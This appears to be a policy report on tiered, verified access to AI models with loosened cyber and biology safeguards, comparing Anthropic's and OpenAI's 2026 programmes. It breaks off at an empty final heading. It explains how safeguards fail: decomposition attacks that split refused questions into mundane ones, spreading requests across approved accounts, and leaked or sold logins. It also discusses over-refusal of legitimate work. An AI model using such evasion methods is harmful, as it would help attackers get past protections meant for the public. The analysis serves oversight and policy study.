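# Tiered and Verified Access to AI Models with Fewer Safeguards

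## What is tiered access, and who wants fewer safeguards?

Tiered access means offering one AI model under different restrictions, with strict ones for the general public and looser ones for customers the developer has checked. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity protections lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens.

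On Fable 5, a separate AI system screens requests. When it detects one that concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that some legitimate scientific or security work could also be sent to the weaker model. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry protections but keep the cybersecurity ones.

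The default tier is the version of a model that anyone can use without vetting. A permissive tier has some safeguards reduced or removed and is open only to approved customers. A trusted access programme is how customers get into a permissive tier. Verification means checking who a customer is and, in some programmes, what work they do. Developers often call it know-your-customer, after the banking rule.

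### Four layers of safeguards

"Safeguards" here means everything that limits what a model will do for a user. Anthropic describes its own as layers, from writing policy and influencing training to enforcing rules in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. Four layers matter for understanding tiers.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI trained to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. The developer has to train another version of the model to remove such a refusal completely.

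A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests to a model or the model's answers, and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. The handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which developers call fallback, works this way. Because the classifier runs outside the model, the developer can relax it for one account and leave it at full strength for another.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration of both layers acting on one request. The user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. On the default GPT-5.5, a classifier may block the request, in which case the user sees a notice that the system has flagged the chat for cybersecurity risk. Otherwise, the model replies but declines to write the exploit and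 offers a scanner for vulnerable versions.

Usage rules are terms that the customer accepts. They do not block requests, but a customer who breaks them can lose the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, among other things, breaking into systems without the owner's authorisation, designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. It expressly allows security research that the system's owner has authorised. However, classifiers can still block a tester who has written permission and obeys every rule, and Anthropic states in the policy that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. Much of the demand for permissive tiers comes from this gap between what the rules allow and what the classifiers block.

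Monitoring mostly works after the fact. The developer keeps records of use, looks for patterns that no single request would reveal, and then warns, slows down or cuts off the customer. Because this depends on stored data, Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days. Under zero data retention, where the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests and answers, most of this monitoring is impossible.

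Developers stack these layers because none of them is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found that safeguards have become harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

A tier can change one layer of safeguards and leave the others in place. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) eases the cybersecurity safeguards for approved security professionals. The biology safeguards and the full Usage Policy still apply to its members, and the model may still refuse some work that the programme allows. Enrolment normally requires data retention, so monitoring stays too. However, an organisation that already has a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention, which weakens monitoring as well as the cybersecurity safeguards.

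### Three ways to build a permissive tier

A developer can train a different model, as OpenAI did in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. The model also gained the ability to analyse compiled software without access to its source code. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the first preview of the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in capability over GPT-5.5.

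The developer can instead keep the model and relax the classifiers. Mythos 5 works this way, as does GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. The React demonstration allows a rough comparison of the two methods. With trusted access, the ordinary GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit that it had withheld under default access. It then declined the user's request to run the exploit against a live web address and offered ways to check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and used it to compromise a test server. OpenAI picked these single examples to advertise the difference, so they show what it meant each level of access to allow but are weak evidence of how reliably the models follow those limits.

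The last method changes only the contract. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company tailor its terms to the mission and legal powers of selected government bodies, for example by allowing lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain. Anthropic weighs, among other things, the agency's legal authority and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. As of March 2026, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels in Anthropic's own scale of safeguards. Outside testers could not detect this kind of tier from the model, because the software can be identical and only the permitted uses differ.

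*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers giving each class of user a separate model. It judges this robust against attack, because an unauthorised user's model would lack the knowledge they want, but impractical, because a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes making the fully capable model widely available and checking permission only when a user tries to use a dangerous capability. A biologist and a novelist would then use the same model, and only the biologist would need credentials.

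### Who asks, and what they object to

Most of the demand comes from dual use, meaning knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The programmer who wrote the code could send it to find and repair the flaws, and someone who has stolen the code could send it to find and exploit them. The request is identical in both cases, so a good answer helps either person.

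A developer that judges requests by their content alone will make two kinds of mistake, which Wybitul calls over-refusal (turning away the programmer) and under-refusal (helping the burglar). Asking users to explain their requests does not solve the problem, since an attacker can invent a job and a good reason. The developer needs information about the user that is hard to fake, and verification is an attempt to get it.

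Developers have built more for security researchers than for any other group. Few researchers need special access for ordinary work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. They run into blocks when they have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, or when a client hires them to test its network by attacking it. OpenAI conceded in February 2026 that such restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's verification programme, put it more strongly, complaining to SecurityBrief that defenders had been "working with reasoning that stops short of how real threats actually operate". He has a product to sell, but his complaint matches the gap between rules and classifiers described above.

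Anthropic restricted biologists more broadly, setting Fable 5 to hand most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. It admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release sooner. Its reason for the restriction was again dual use. Predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell helps in designing gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Wybitul's test case is a more ordinary question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this routinely, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system.

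Large companies often object to the record-keeping. A firm that sends a model its source code or its clients' files may not want the developer to hold copies for a month. There is little direct testimony from such firms here, but Anthropic's concessions suggest that retention matters to them. It exempts some organisations from retention and is preparing a scheme that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI has moved the other way for its most permissive models. It warned in April 2026 that access might come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who use third-party platforms, where OpenAI has less information about who they are.

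Governments object to the usage rules. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that US law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance. Changing the classifier settings would not help an agency if its contract forbids the intended use. The agency would need different terms or a government version such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers.

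Another group is adults who want fewer limits on content, especially sexual content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes and erotic chat for all users, and the two programmes it names for adjusted safeguards cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. These customers have no professional credential to show, and what they want mostly poses no dual-use problem. Their case for access is that they are adults, so a tier for them would naturally check age.

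The groups object to different layers of safeguards, so no single less restricted model would suit them all. For example, a bank that wants no records kept gains nothing from a model that writes exploits.

### Staged release and open weights

In a staged release, a few customers get a model first and the public gets it later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 at the request of President Trump's administration, which had to approve each early customer. OpenAI called the restriction a temporary step on the "path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Under tiered access, the difference is meant to last. For example, OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-5.5-Cyber to the general public after a testing period ends.

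The two can run together. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, under an initiative that it announced in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said then that it hoped to let all users have models of that class once it had built better safeguards. Less than three months later the public got Fable 5, so in one respect the April release was a first stage. But the public version came with classifiers, and the original group moved to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity ones. A queue had turned into a tier. (Both models then went offline within days, when the administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group before Fable 5.)

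When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the resulting access as permanent and widely distributed. The developer also loses most of the four layers. It cannot monitor a model on someone else's machine, and whoever runs the model can leave out the classifier. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can train them away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses how vulnerable such models are to tampering, and its survey of developers' documentation found no mention of training methods meant to resist tampering. The licence still applies, and careful companies will follow it, but criminals will not.

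Some authors use "tier" in another sense. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting models by capability, with small teaching models released openly and stronger ones requiring registration, identity checks and monitoring, so that someone identifiable is accountable for their use. Under that scheme the public and specialists use different models, whereas Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.

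### Two rival claims

Developers argue that tiered access helps preserve safeguards on their default models, because if a penetration tester can apply for a looser version, they have less reason to loosen the one everyone else uses. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that broad access to general models with safeguards "can coexist" with more granular controls for riskier capabilities.

The opposing claim is that tiers spread weaker safeguards where the public cannot see them. The programmes have grown. Project Glasswing began with eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. By October 2026, an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply to Anthropic's verification programme, which aims to decide entry-level applications within two days. On a Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation. OpenAI announced in April that it was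 expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Where the government picks the customers, the criteria can also be unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described confusion outside the administration over the "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models.

Growth on this scale is consistent with both claims. The first is better supported if the defaults stay strict as the programmes expand and the people admitted are the ones the developers intended. If the defaults loosen anyway, or the wrong people get in, the tiers have only added more places where the safeguards are weak.

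## Why might two sets of safeguards be better than one, and when would they be worse?

The developers' claim depends on how well a safeguard can distinguish attackers from honest users by their requests. A classifier in effect scores each request for danger, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. In dual-use work, attackers and honest users often ask for the same thing, so changing that threshold changes how many people get an answer but hardly changes the proportion of attackers among them. If attackers phrased their requests differently, some threshold would stop most of them and let most honest users through.

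Attackers can exploit this overlap. Wybitul describes "decomposition attacks", in which someone takes a question that a model would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, and splits it into mundane questions that it would answer. Training the model to resist trickery does not help much, because the individual questions don't use any. Blocking all of them would stop the attack, but it would also stop virologists who ask such questions in their work.

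Checking identity gives the developer a second piece of information. It helps screen out malicious applicants only if the developer asks for something that honest applicants can supply more easily. A passport is weak evidence, since criminals have passports too. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, mainly to deter some people and leave a trail for investigators. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is stronger evidence, because few people who don't work with pathogens have one.

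### What the 2025 proposals would do

Wybitul's system refuses ambiguous requests by default and lets users unlock particular subjects. The developer, with help from experts, sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and sets an access requirement for each. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, but protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer the model produces and checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, it can refuse and name the missing credential. When the classification is uncertain, it can instead let the model write an answer, but keep fuller logs and review the answer before the user sees it.

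The sorting is likely to be difficult. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms and compounds, but models provide knowledge in much smaller pieces. Experts would have to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into pieces such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment, then judge how often each piece serves a harmful purpose. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, since it lists precursors as well as finished weapons, but concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Wybitul also acknowledges that nobody has tested a classifier on these risk categories, that some certificates do not exist in every country, and that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance.

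To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans for biological keywords, and about 0.85% matched. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would therefore affect less than 1% of queries, not far above the roughly 0.5% that one existing classifier system refuses by mistake. This is decent evidence that most people would never notice the checks, but much weaker evidence that the affected users would be content, since a virologist without an acceptable certificate might be blocked on most of a day's questions.

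Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts more weight on what happens after approval. The developer would first decide which uses justify access and ask applicants for a statement of purpose, much as universities review proposals for dual-use research. It would then check identity documents, terrorist watchlists, press reports and the applicant's past queries. After granting access, the developer would keep comparing the customer's queries with the stated purpose and watch for the warning signs that banks use, such as a jump in activity, a new account owner or a connection from a sanctioned country. The paper also suggests penalties for customers who share an approved account.

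People also get around such checks in banking. US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split theirs across days or accounts, and lawmakers eventually made the splitting a crime. Someone running a decomposition attack could similarly spread the questions over several approved accounts, so no single account would look suspicious. The DeepMind paper calls access controls in AI "relatively nascent" and does not settle how strict they should be.

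*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that developers could apply safeguards to new anonymous accounts and remove them for enterprise customers. It also points out that verification makes bans more effective, because a banned user has to pass the identity check again instead of opening another anonymous account in minutes. But it lists validating customers' information among its "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. The proposal therefore depends on a step that the paper itself treats as unsolved. Enterprise status seems a particularly weak credential, because it shows that a company is paying but reveals little about which of its employees will use the model or why.

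In cybersecurity, another argument for two sets of safeguards is that refusing to help defenders does not disarm attackers. Attackers may be able to use a downloadable model slightly behind the best ones, steal a better one or, if they work for a state, build their own. The term "differential access" comes from a 2025 report, and a 2026 Lawfare article by the same people defines it as shaping access to advanced AI to tilt the balance in cybersecurity towards defence. Under the report's approach, developers would promote weak capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the strongest to all but a few defenders.

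Under this approach, the developer decides who qualifies by considering a customer's honesty, how securely the customer could handle a powerful model, and how many other people depend on the customer's security. A company that makes a widely used operating system would rank above a small retailer, even if both have good intentions. In one illustrative scheme, the highest-ranked defenders could automate entire attacks with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers could produce an exploit to prove that a flaw exists, but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would keep the default safeguards.

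The 2025 report acknowledges several weaknesses in tiered access. Defenders with special access become attractive targets for spies and thieves. Tiers may also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, because water utilities, schools and hospitals often lack the staff to use advanced tools. And it is hard to decide how strict each tier should be without a better understanding of which AI-enabled attacks are most likely. In 2026 the same writers complained in Lawfare that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's broader programme had a concrete plan for using access to improve defences at the organisations that need them most.

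### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 people want dual-use help and 100 of them are malicious. If verification admits 70% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, the permissive tier serves 6,930 honest users and 5 malicious ones. Fewer than one approved user in a thousand is malicious, which would be a very good result.

Now suppose that 1% of the honest accounts leak to malicious people whom the check turned away, because someone steals a password, sells a login or shares it with the wrong colleague. If each leaked account reaches one new person, about 69 more malicious users get in, making 74 in all. Even a perfect check that rejected all 100 malicious applicants would leave about 69 of them with access. Honest customers outnumber malicious ones by so much that a small leak rate among honest accounts lets in more malicious users than mistakes in the vetting do.

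Whether 74 is a good or bad number depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

| Policy | Honest users served | Malicious users served |
|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Verified tier, no accounts leak | 6,930 | 5 |
| Verified tier, 1% of honest accounts leak | 6,930 | 74 |
| Filter on text alone, answers 70% of requests | 6,930 | 70 |
| Open access | 9,900 | 100 |

Compared with blocking everyone, the leaky tier helps 6,930 honest people and 74 malicious ones. Compared with open access, it keeps out 26 malicious people but also 2,970 honest ones. The comparison with a text filter is closest to the original argument for tiers. If the two groups' requests are indistinguishable, a filter that answers 70% of them will serve about 70 malicious users. Verification cuts that number to 5 if nothing leaks, but at a leak rate of 1% it serves slightly more malicious users than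 the filter.

Wybitul argues that access controls can be a "strict improvement" for over-refusals if developers demand verification only for requests that they would otherwise refuse. This is right for users, who can ignore the offer and be no worse off. Wybitul also claims that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. In the example, the checks exclude 95% of adversaries, but most get in anyway through other people's accounts. Strict checks are therefore not enough unless developers also limit what happens to accounts after approval.

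The table shows the number of people but not how much damage each can do. A developer that gave everyone the same access would probably choose a fairly cautious model, whereas a permissive tier might help with whole attacks. Suppose the permissive model lets each malicious user do *k* times the harm they could do with the model open to everyone. Total harm is then 74*k* under the leaky tier and 100 under open access, so the tier is worse once *k* passes about 1.35. With no leaks, *k* would have to exceed 20. At a leak rate of 0.1%, which lets in about 12 malicious users, the break-even point is roughly 8. A small change in the leak rate or a modest increase in what the permissive model will do can therefore reverse the conclusion.

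Nobody knows *k* for a real programme. Good monitoring lowers it. If the developer notices a stolen account within an hour and closes it, the thief may accomplish less than an anonymous user of an open model would in a month. But people who steal or buy an account are probably more capable and determined than the average malicious user, which raises *k*. The zero for blocking everyone is also too low, because some of those 100 people will find another model. The more good alternatives they have, the less harm the developer prevents by refusing them, and the less harm a leak adds.

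### The hidden-concession argument

The objections so far concern the wrong people getting in. A different objection would apply even if every customer were honest and no account ever leaked. It goes like this:

1. A developer can give approved customers concessions that the public never sees.
2. A concession that the public never sees costs the developer no reputation.
3. Concern for reputation is a large part of what makes developers keep safety promises that no law enforces.
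4. So tiers weaken the pressure to keep those promises.

Loosened safeguards are plausibly harder for outsiders to notice in a permissive tier than in a default model. Anyone can test a default model and publish comparisons with the previous version, but only customers can test a permissive tier, and they have little reason to complain that it is too permissive. The 2025 report on differential access noted that competing developers may be tempted to undercut each other by offering less monitoring or shorter data retention, because customers like privacy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets the two companies keep frightening hacking abilities away from the public while still selling them, at a time when both are considering a stock market listing.

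Government involvement could make the decisions even harder to see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of who may use frontier models from open politics to national security. If that is right, the public may not know what a concession contains or why it was made.

The premise about reputation is too strong. Journalists, former employees or court cases can reveal concessions, and a company that hid one may suffer more than a company that announced it. But the argument still holds if hidden concessions only hurt a company less on average. A developer weighing a valuable contract against a small chance of embarrassment in two years may well take the contract.

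Developers also face pressures other than their reputation with the public. Employees can object, customers can worry about their own liability, and governments can threaten regulation. Some of these groups see the permissive tiers even when the public does not. I expect their pressure to help most against concessions that alarm insiders, and least against gradual ones, such as a slightly wider definition of who counts as a defender.

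One reply to the argument is that many tiers are public. When OpenAI announced its trusted access programme in February 2026, in a post that also promised stronger baseline safeguards for all users, critics could see that a looser version existed and argue about whether it should. This answers the objection about the existence of a tier and partly about its rules, but not about individual exceptions, because a company can publish a programme page and still negotiate different terms with a large customer. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much detail developers publish.

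Developers also reply that, without tiers, the same customers would press for a looser default or might move to a competitor that had one. On this view, a tier gives only some customers a concession that the developer would otherwise have made to everyone. I find this persuasive for customers with a strong professional need and real alternatives, but less so where the tier itself creates demand. Axios reported that security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators had been "scrambling for access", and some may have wanted it partly to avoid lacking what a competitor had. A developer with no permissive tier would face less of this pressure and might find it easier to say no.

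Even after these replies, the dispute is partly empirical. If the objection is right, developers will loosen permissive tiers further than they would dare in public, and perhaps later let the defaults loosen too as the looser behaviour comes to seem normal. If the defence is right, the defaults will hold because the customers with the best reasons to complain about them can use a permissive tier instead.

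### Four tests

Judging whether the boundary between the tiers holds requires an estimate of how many malicious people end up using the permissive tier, including through honest customers' accounts. Counts of rejected applications don't provide this estimate. Counts of closed accounts are ambiguous, because a high number could mean either poor vetting or vigilant monitoring. The most useful figures would be how often outsiders gain access to approved accounts, how long the developer takes to notice, and what the outsiders manage to do in the meantime.

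Comparing how much harmful help a determined stranger can get from the default before and after a change in safeguards is a better test of whether it has stayed strict than the rate of blocking. A lower blocking rate doesn't necessarily mean weaker safeguards, because a developer that improves its classifier may block fewer honest programmers without helping any more attackers. Even if the default stays strict, the tier may not be the reason, since fear of regulation could have the same effect.

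Verified access may not meet the demand for fewer safeguards. In the invented example, verification turns away 2,970 honest people, who may keep asking for looser defaults or leave for models with fewer safeguards. A programme that relies on employers and certificates will tend to miss independent researchers and people in countries whose institutions the developer does not recognise. Large companies could be satisfied while these people are not. The defaults might then stay strict simply because the most influential customers had stopped complaining. The developer's argument about pressure would hold, but many of the people whom tiers are supposed to serve would still lack access.

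Two sets of safeguards are easier to trust if outsiders can check how they are applied. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that developers can assign tiers quickly under their own frameworks but that nobody independent verifies the result, and it recommends that an outside evaluation body certify them. An outsider would need to know at least who qualifies, which safeguards are removed, what exceptions exist and how often accounts leak. Developers hold nearly all of this information, so without outside checks, even favourable answers to other questions about the system would be hard to trust. Where governments are involved, some of the information may be deliberately kept secret. RUSI reports that a US executive order provides for the government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for which models count is classified.

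## How do the cybersecurity tiers work, and how much do they remove?

OpenAI and Anthropic each rebuilt their cybersecurity programmes several times in 2026 and arrived at similar designs. Both let individuals join an entry tier for defensive work and have stricter tiers for organisations whose work includes attacking systems. They differ in what they check and how they turn on access. Anthropic has also published a test of how much protection its tiers remove.

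### OpenAI's first three steps

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer blocks on security work, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The identity check required a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Members still had to follow the usage rules, and OpenAI said it would keep preventing data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. It argued that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some with downloadable weights, so its own models should strengthen defences from the outset.

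In April OpenAI added tiers above the identity check for customers willing to show that they were defenders, and gave those in the highest tiers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. It said it wanted objective criteria and automated checks because it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is easier for the lower tiers, since software can match a face to a passport, but deciding whether a company does defensive work takes judgement. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted.

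By May there were three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Classifiers blocked approved members of Trusted Access for Cyber less often when they analysed malware, reverse-engineered compiled programs, wrote intrusion-detection rules or checked that a patch worked. The classifiers still blocked credential theft, techniques for hiding inside a network, and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, went to a small number of defenders of critical infrastructure for penetration testing and red teaming (simulating an attacker to test an organisation's defences).

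The React demonstration described earlier came from this release and shows how OpenAI separated the tiers. With default access, the model could describe a flaw but not prove it, and the notice that blocked the user included instructions for applying to the programme. With trusted access, the user received an exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. Testing against a live target required GPT-5.5-Cyber.

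In the demonstration, GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack even though the user gave no evidence of owning the live address. At that level, the main protections for strangers' systems are customer vetting, monitoring and the contract. OpenAI acknowledged something close to this when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who was using the model, which systems they were targeting, and whether anyone had authorised the work.

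From June, OpenAI also required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces ordinary passwords with sign-in methods that are hard to phish. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system was resistant to phishing.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Under the rules in force in November 2026, an individual must set up a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a physical security key (a small device used to sign in) before starting the identity check. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18, and its support staff cannot overrule a failed check. The programme is not available in every region.

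The key must hold a sign-in credential that nobody can copy off the device, and OpenAI must be able to verify the key's make and model during registration. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Members who turn off the security setting, or no longer have a qualifying key on the account, can lose their approval and have to repeat the identity check. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

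These measures inconvenience honest members, but they address one of the leaks in the invented example, where a thief gets in with a stolen password. They do less about a member who sells access and hands over the key too. They also cannot correct a mistake in the vetting, and OpenAI has had to remove some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process.

Organisations apply through a separate intake and must turn on access after they are approved. For software that calls the model directly, an owner of the organisation must enable Daybreak on a specific project other than the default one. Each request must then specify a Daybreak level; otherwise, the standard safeguards apply. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an administrator grants access to selected roles and the user turns on a switch.

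These settings make it harder for a company to accidentally loosen the safeguards for everyone. If a bank's security team has Red access, for example, the bank's customer-service chatbot should keep the public safeguards as long as it runs in a different project. But the settings depend on the bank's own administrators, who decide which employees get the approved roles.

The effect of approval also varies by model. With Blue access, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Users need Red access to get fewer refusals from Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, although OpenAI says it is working to extend this to Blue users of Astra. All Red organisations can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval, and customers can reach it only from approved internet addresses. Red therefore has two levels in effect, and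 OpenAI can limit a new model to the upper level while offering a slightly older one to other Red organisations.

Even approved customers can still run into refusals, blocks and fallback to another model. OpenAI says possible causes include ambiguity and requests that look offensive or abusive. Honest and malicious people can send identical requests, and Daybreak reduces this problem, but a classifier still evaluates the text and can be wrong.

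### Anthropic's route to three tiers

Anthropic, by contrast, offered its strongest model to a few large organisations in its first programme, Project Glasswing, and only later built an entry tier for that class of model. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing in April. After the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it expanded the project, Anthropic said a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

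The original Cyber Verification Program was free and ran alongside Glasswing. It covered only weaker models, from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines. According to Cycode, a software security company that joined, Anthropic always blocked activities with little legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, but could lift the blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, for approved members.

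In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extended the same split to the stronger models. A security firm outside the Glasswing group therefore had to choose between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described plans to expand the verification programme beyond Opus and Sonnet.

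On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models, so a higher tier now brings fewer blocks instead of a stronger model. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the most permissive tier. They did not need new approval for models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

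Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish reprint of part of the announcement, lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among the organisations that qualify. This partly addresses the worry that tiers would leave such organisations behind, though a hospital still needs someone who knows how to use the access.

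The entry requirements are light. An individual shows Anthropic a physical photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Help Net Security reported that individual researchers would need a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's application instructions do not list one. If the instructions are complete, the main evidence that an individual is a defender is their own description of their work, which an attacker could easily fake.

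Red Team Access is open only to organisations and also allows penetration testing, exploit development and building attack tools. The evidence required is much harder to fake. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, membership of an established incident-response forum or a recent public credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

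A patient criminal group could perhaps assemble the small-firm package, since that requires only a company, some time and two qualified people. But doing so would take far more work than passing the ID check for Defense Access, and it would leave named people for investigators to find.

Red Team members must also attest to several controls, including background checks, devices that the organisation manages and limits on outgoing network traffic, so Anthropic is relying on the applicant's word for some of this. Its software enforces other limits. No more than 75 people in one organisation may have Red Team Access, and every administrator counts towards that number. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down.

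Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and name the tasks that Red Team Access does not allow. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify.

By default, approval in any tier covers only work on the organisation's own systems, or independent bug hunting within the programme's rules. A security firm that wants to use the access for clients needs separate approval for each service. It can get this if its own staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. It may also sell a defensive product built on the model if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model,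 which would give looser safeguards to people Anthropic had not checked.

Google is both a customer and a distributor in these arrangements. It was one of Glasswing's launch partners, and organisations can use all three of Anthropic's tiers through Google's cloud.

| Tier | Who can join | Main checks | What it opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | ID and hardware key for individuals; separate intake for organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reduced refusals on Astra and Terra |
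| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval from Blue | Fewer refusals on Astra and Terra; GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with extra approval | Approval for the model; list of permitted internet addresses | GPT-6 Cyber | Activities against the usage rules |
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | ID or business registration; description of work | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of flaws | Penetration testing, attack tools |
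| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation or other proof of security work; stricter account controls | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Deploying ransomware, physical damage, tests of high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems | Activities banned in every tier, such as extortion |

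### How much protection the tiers remove

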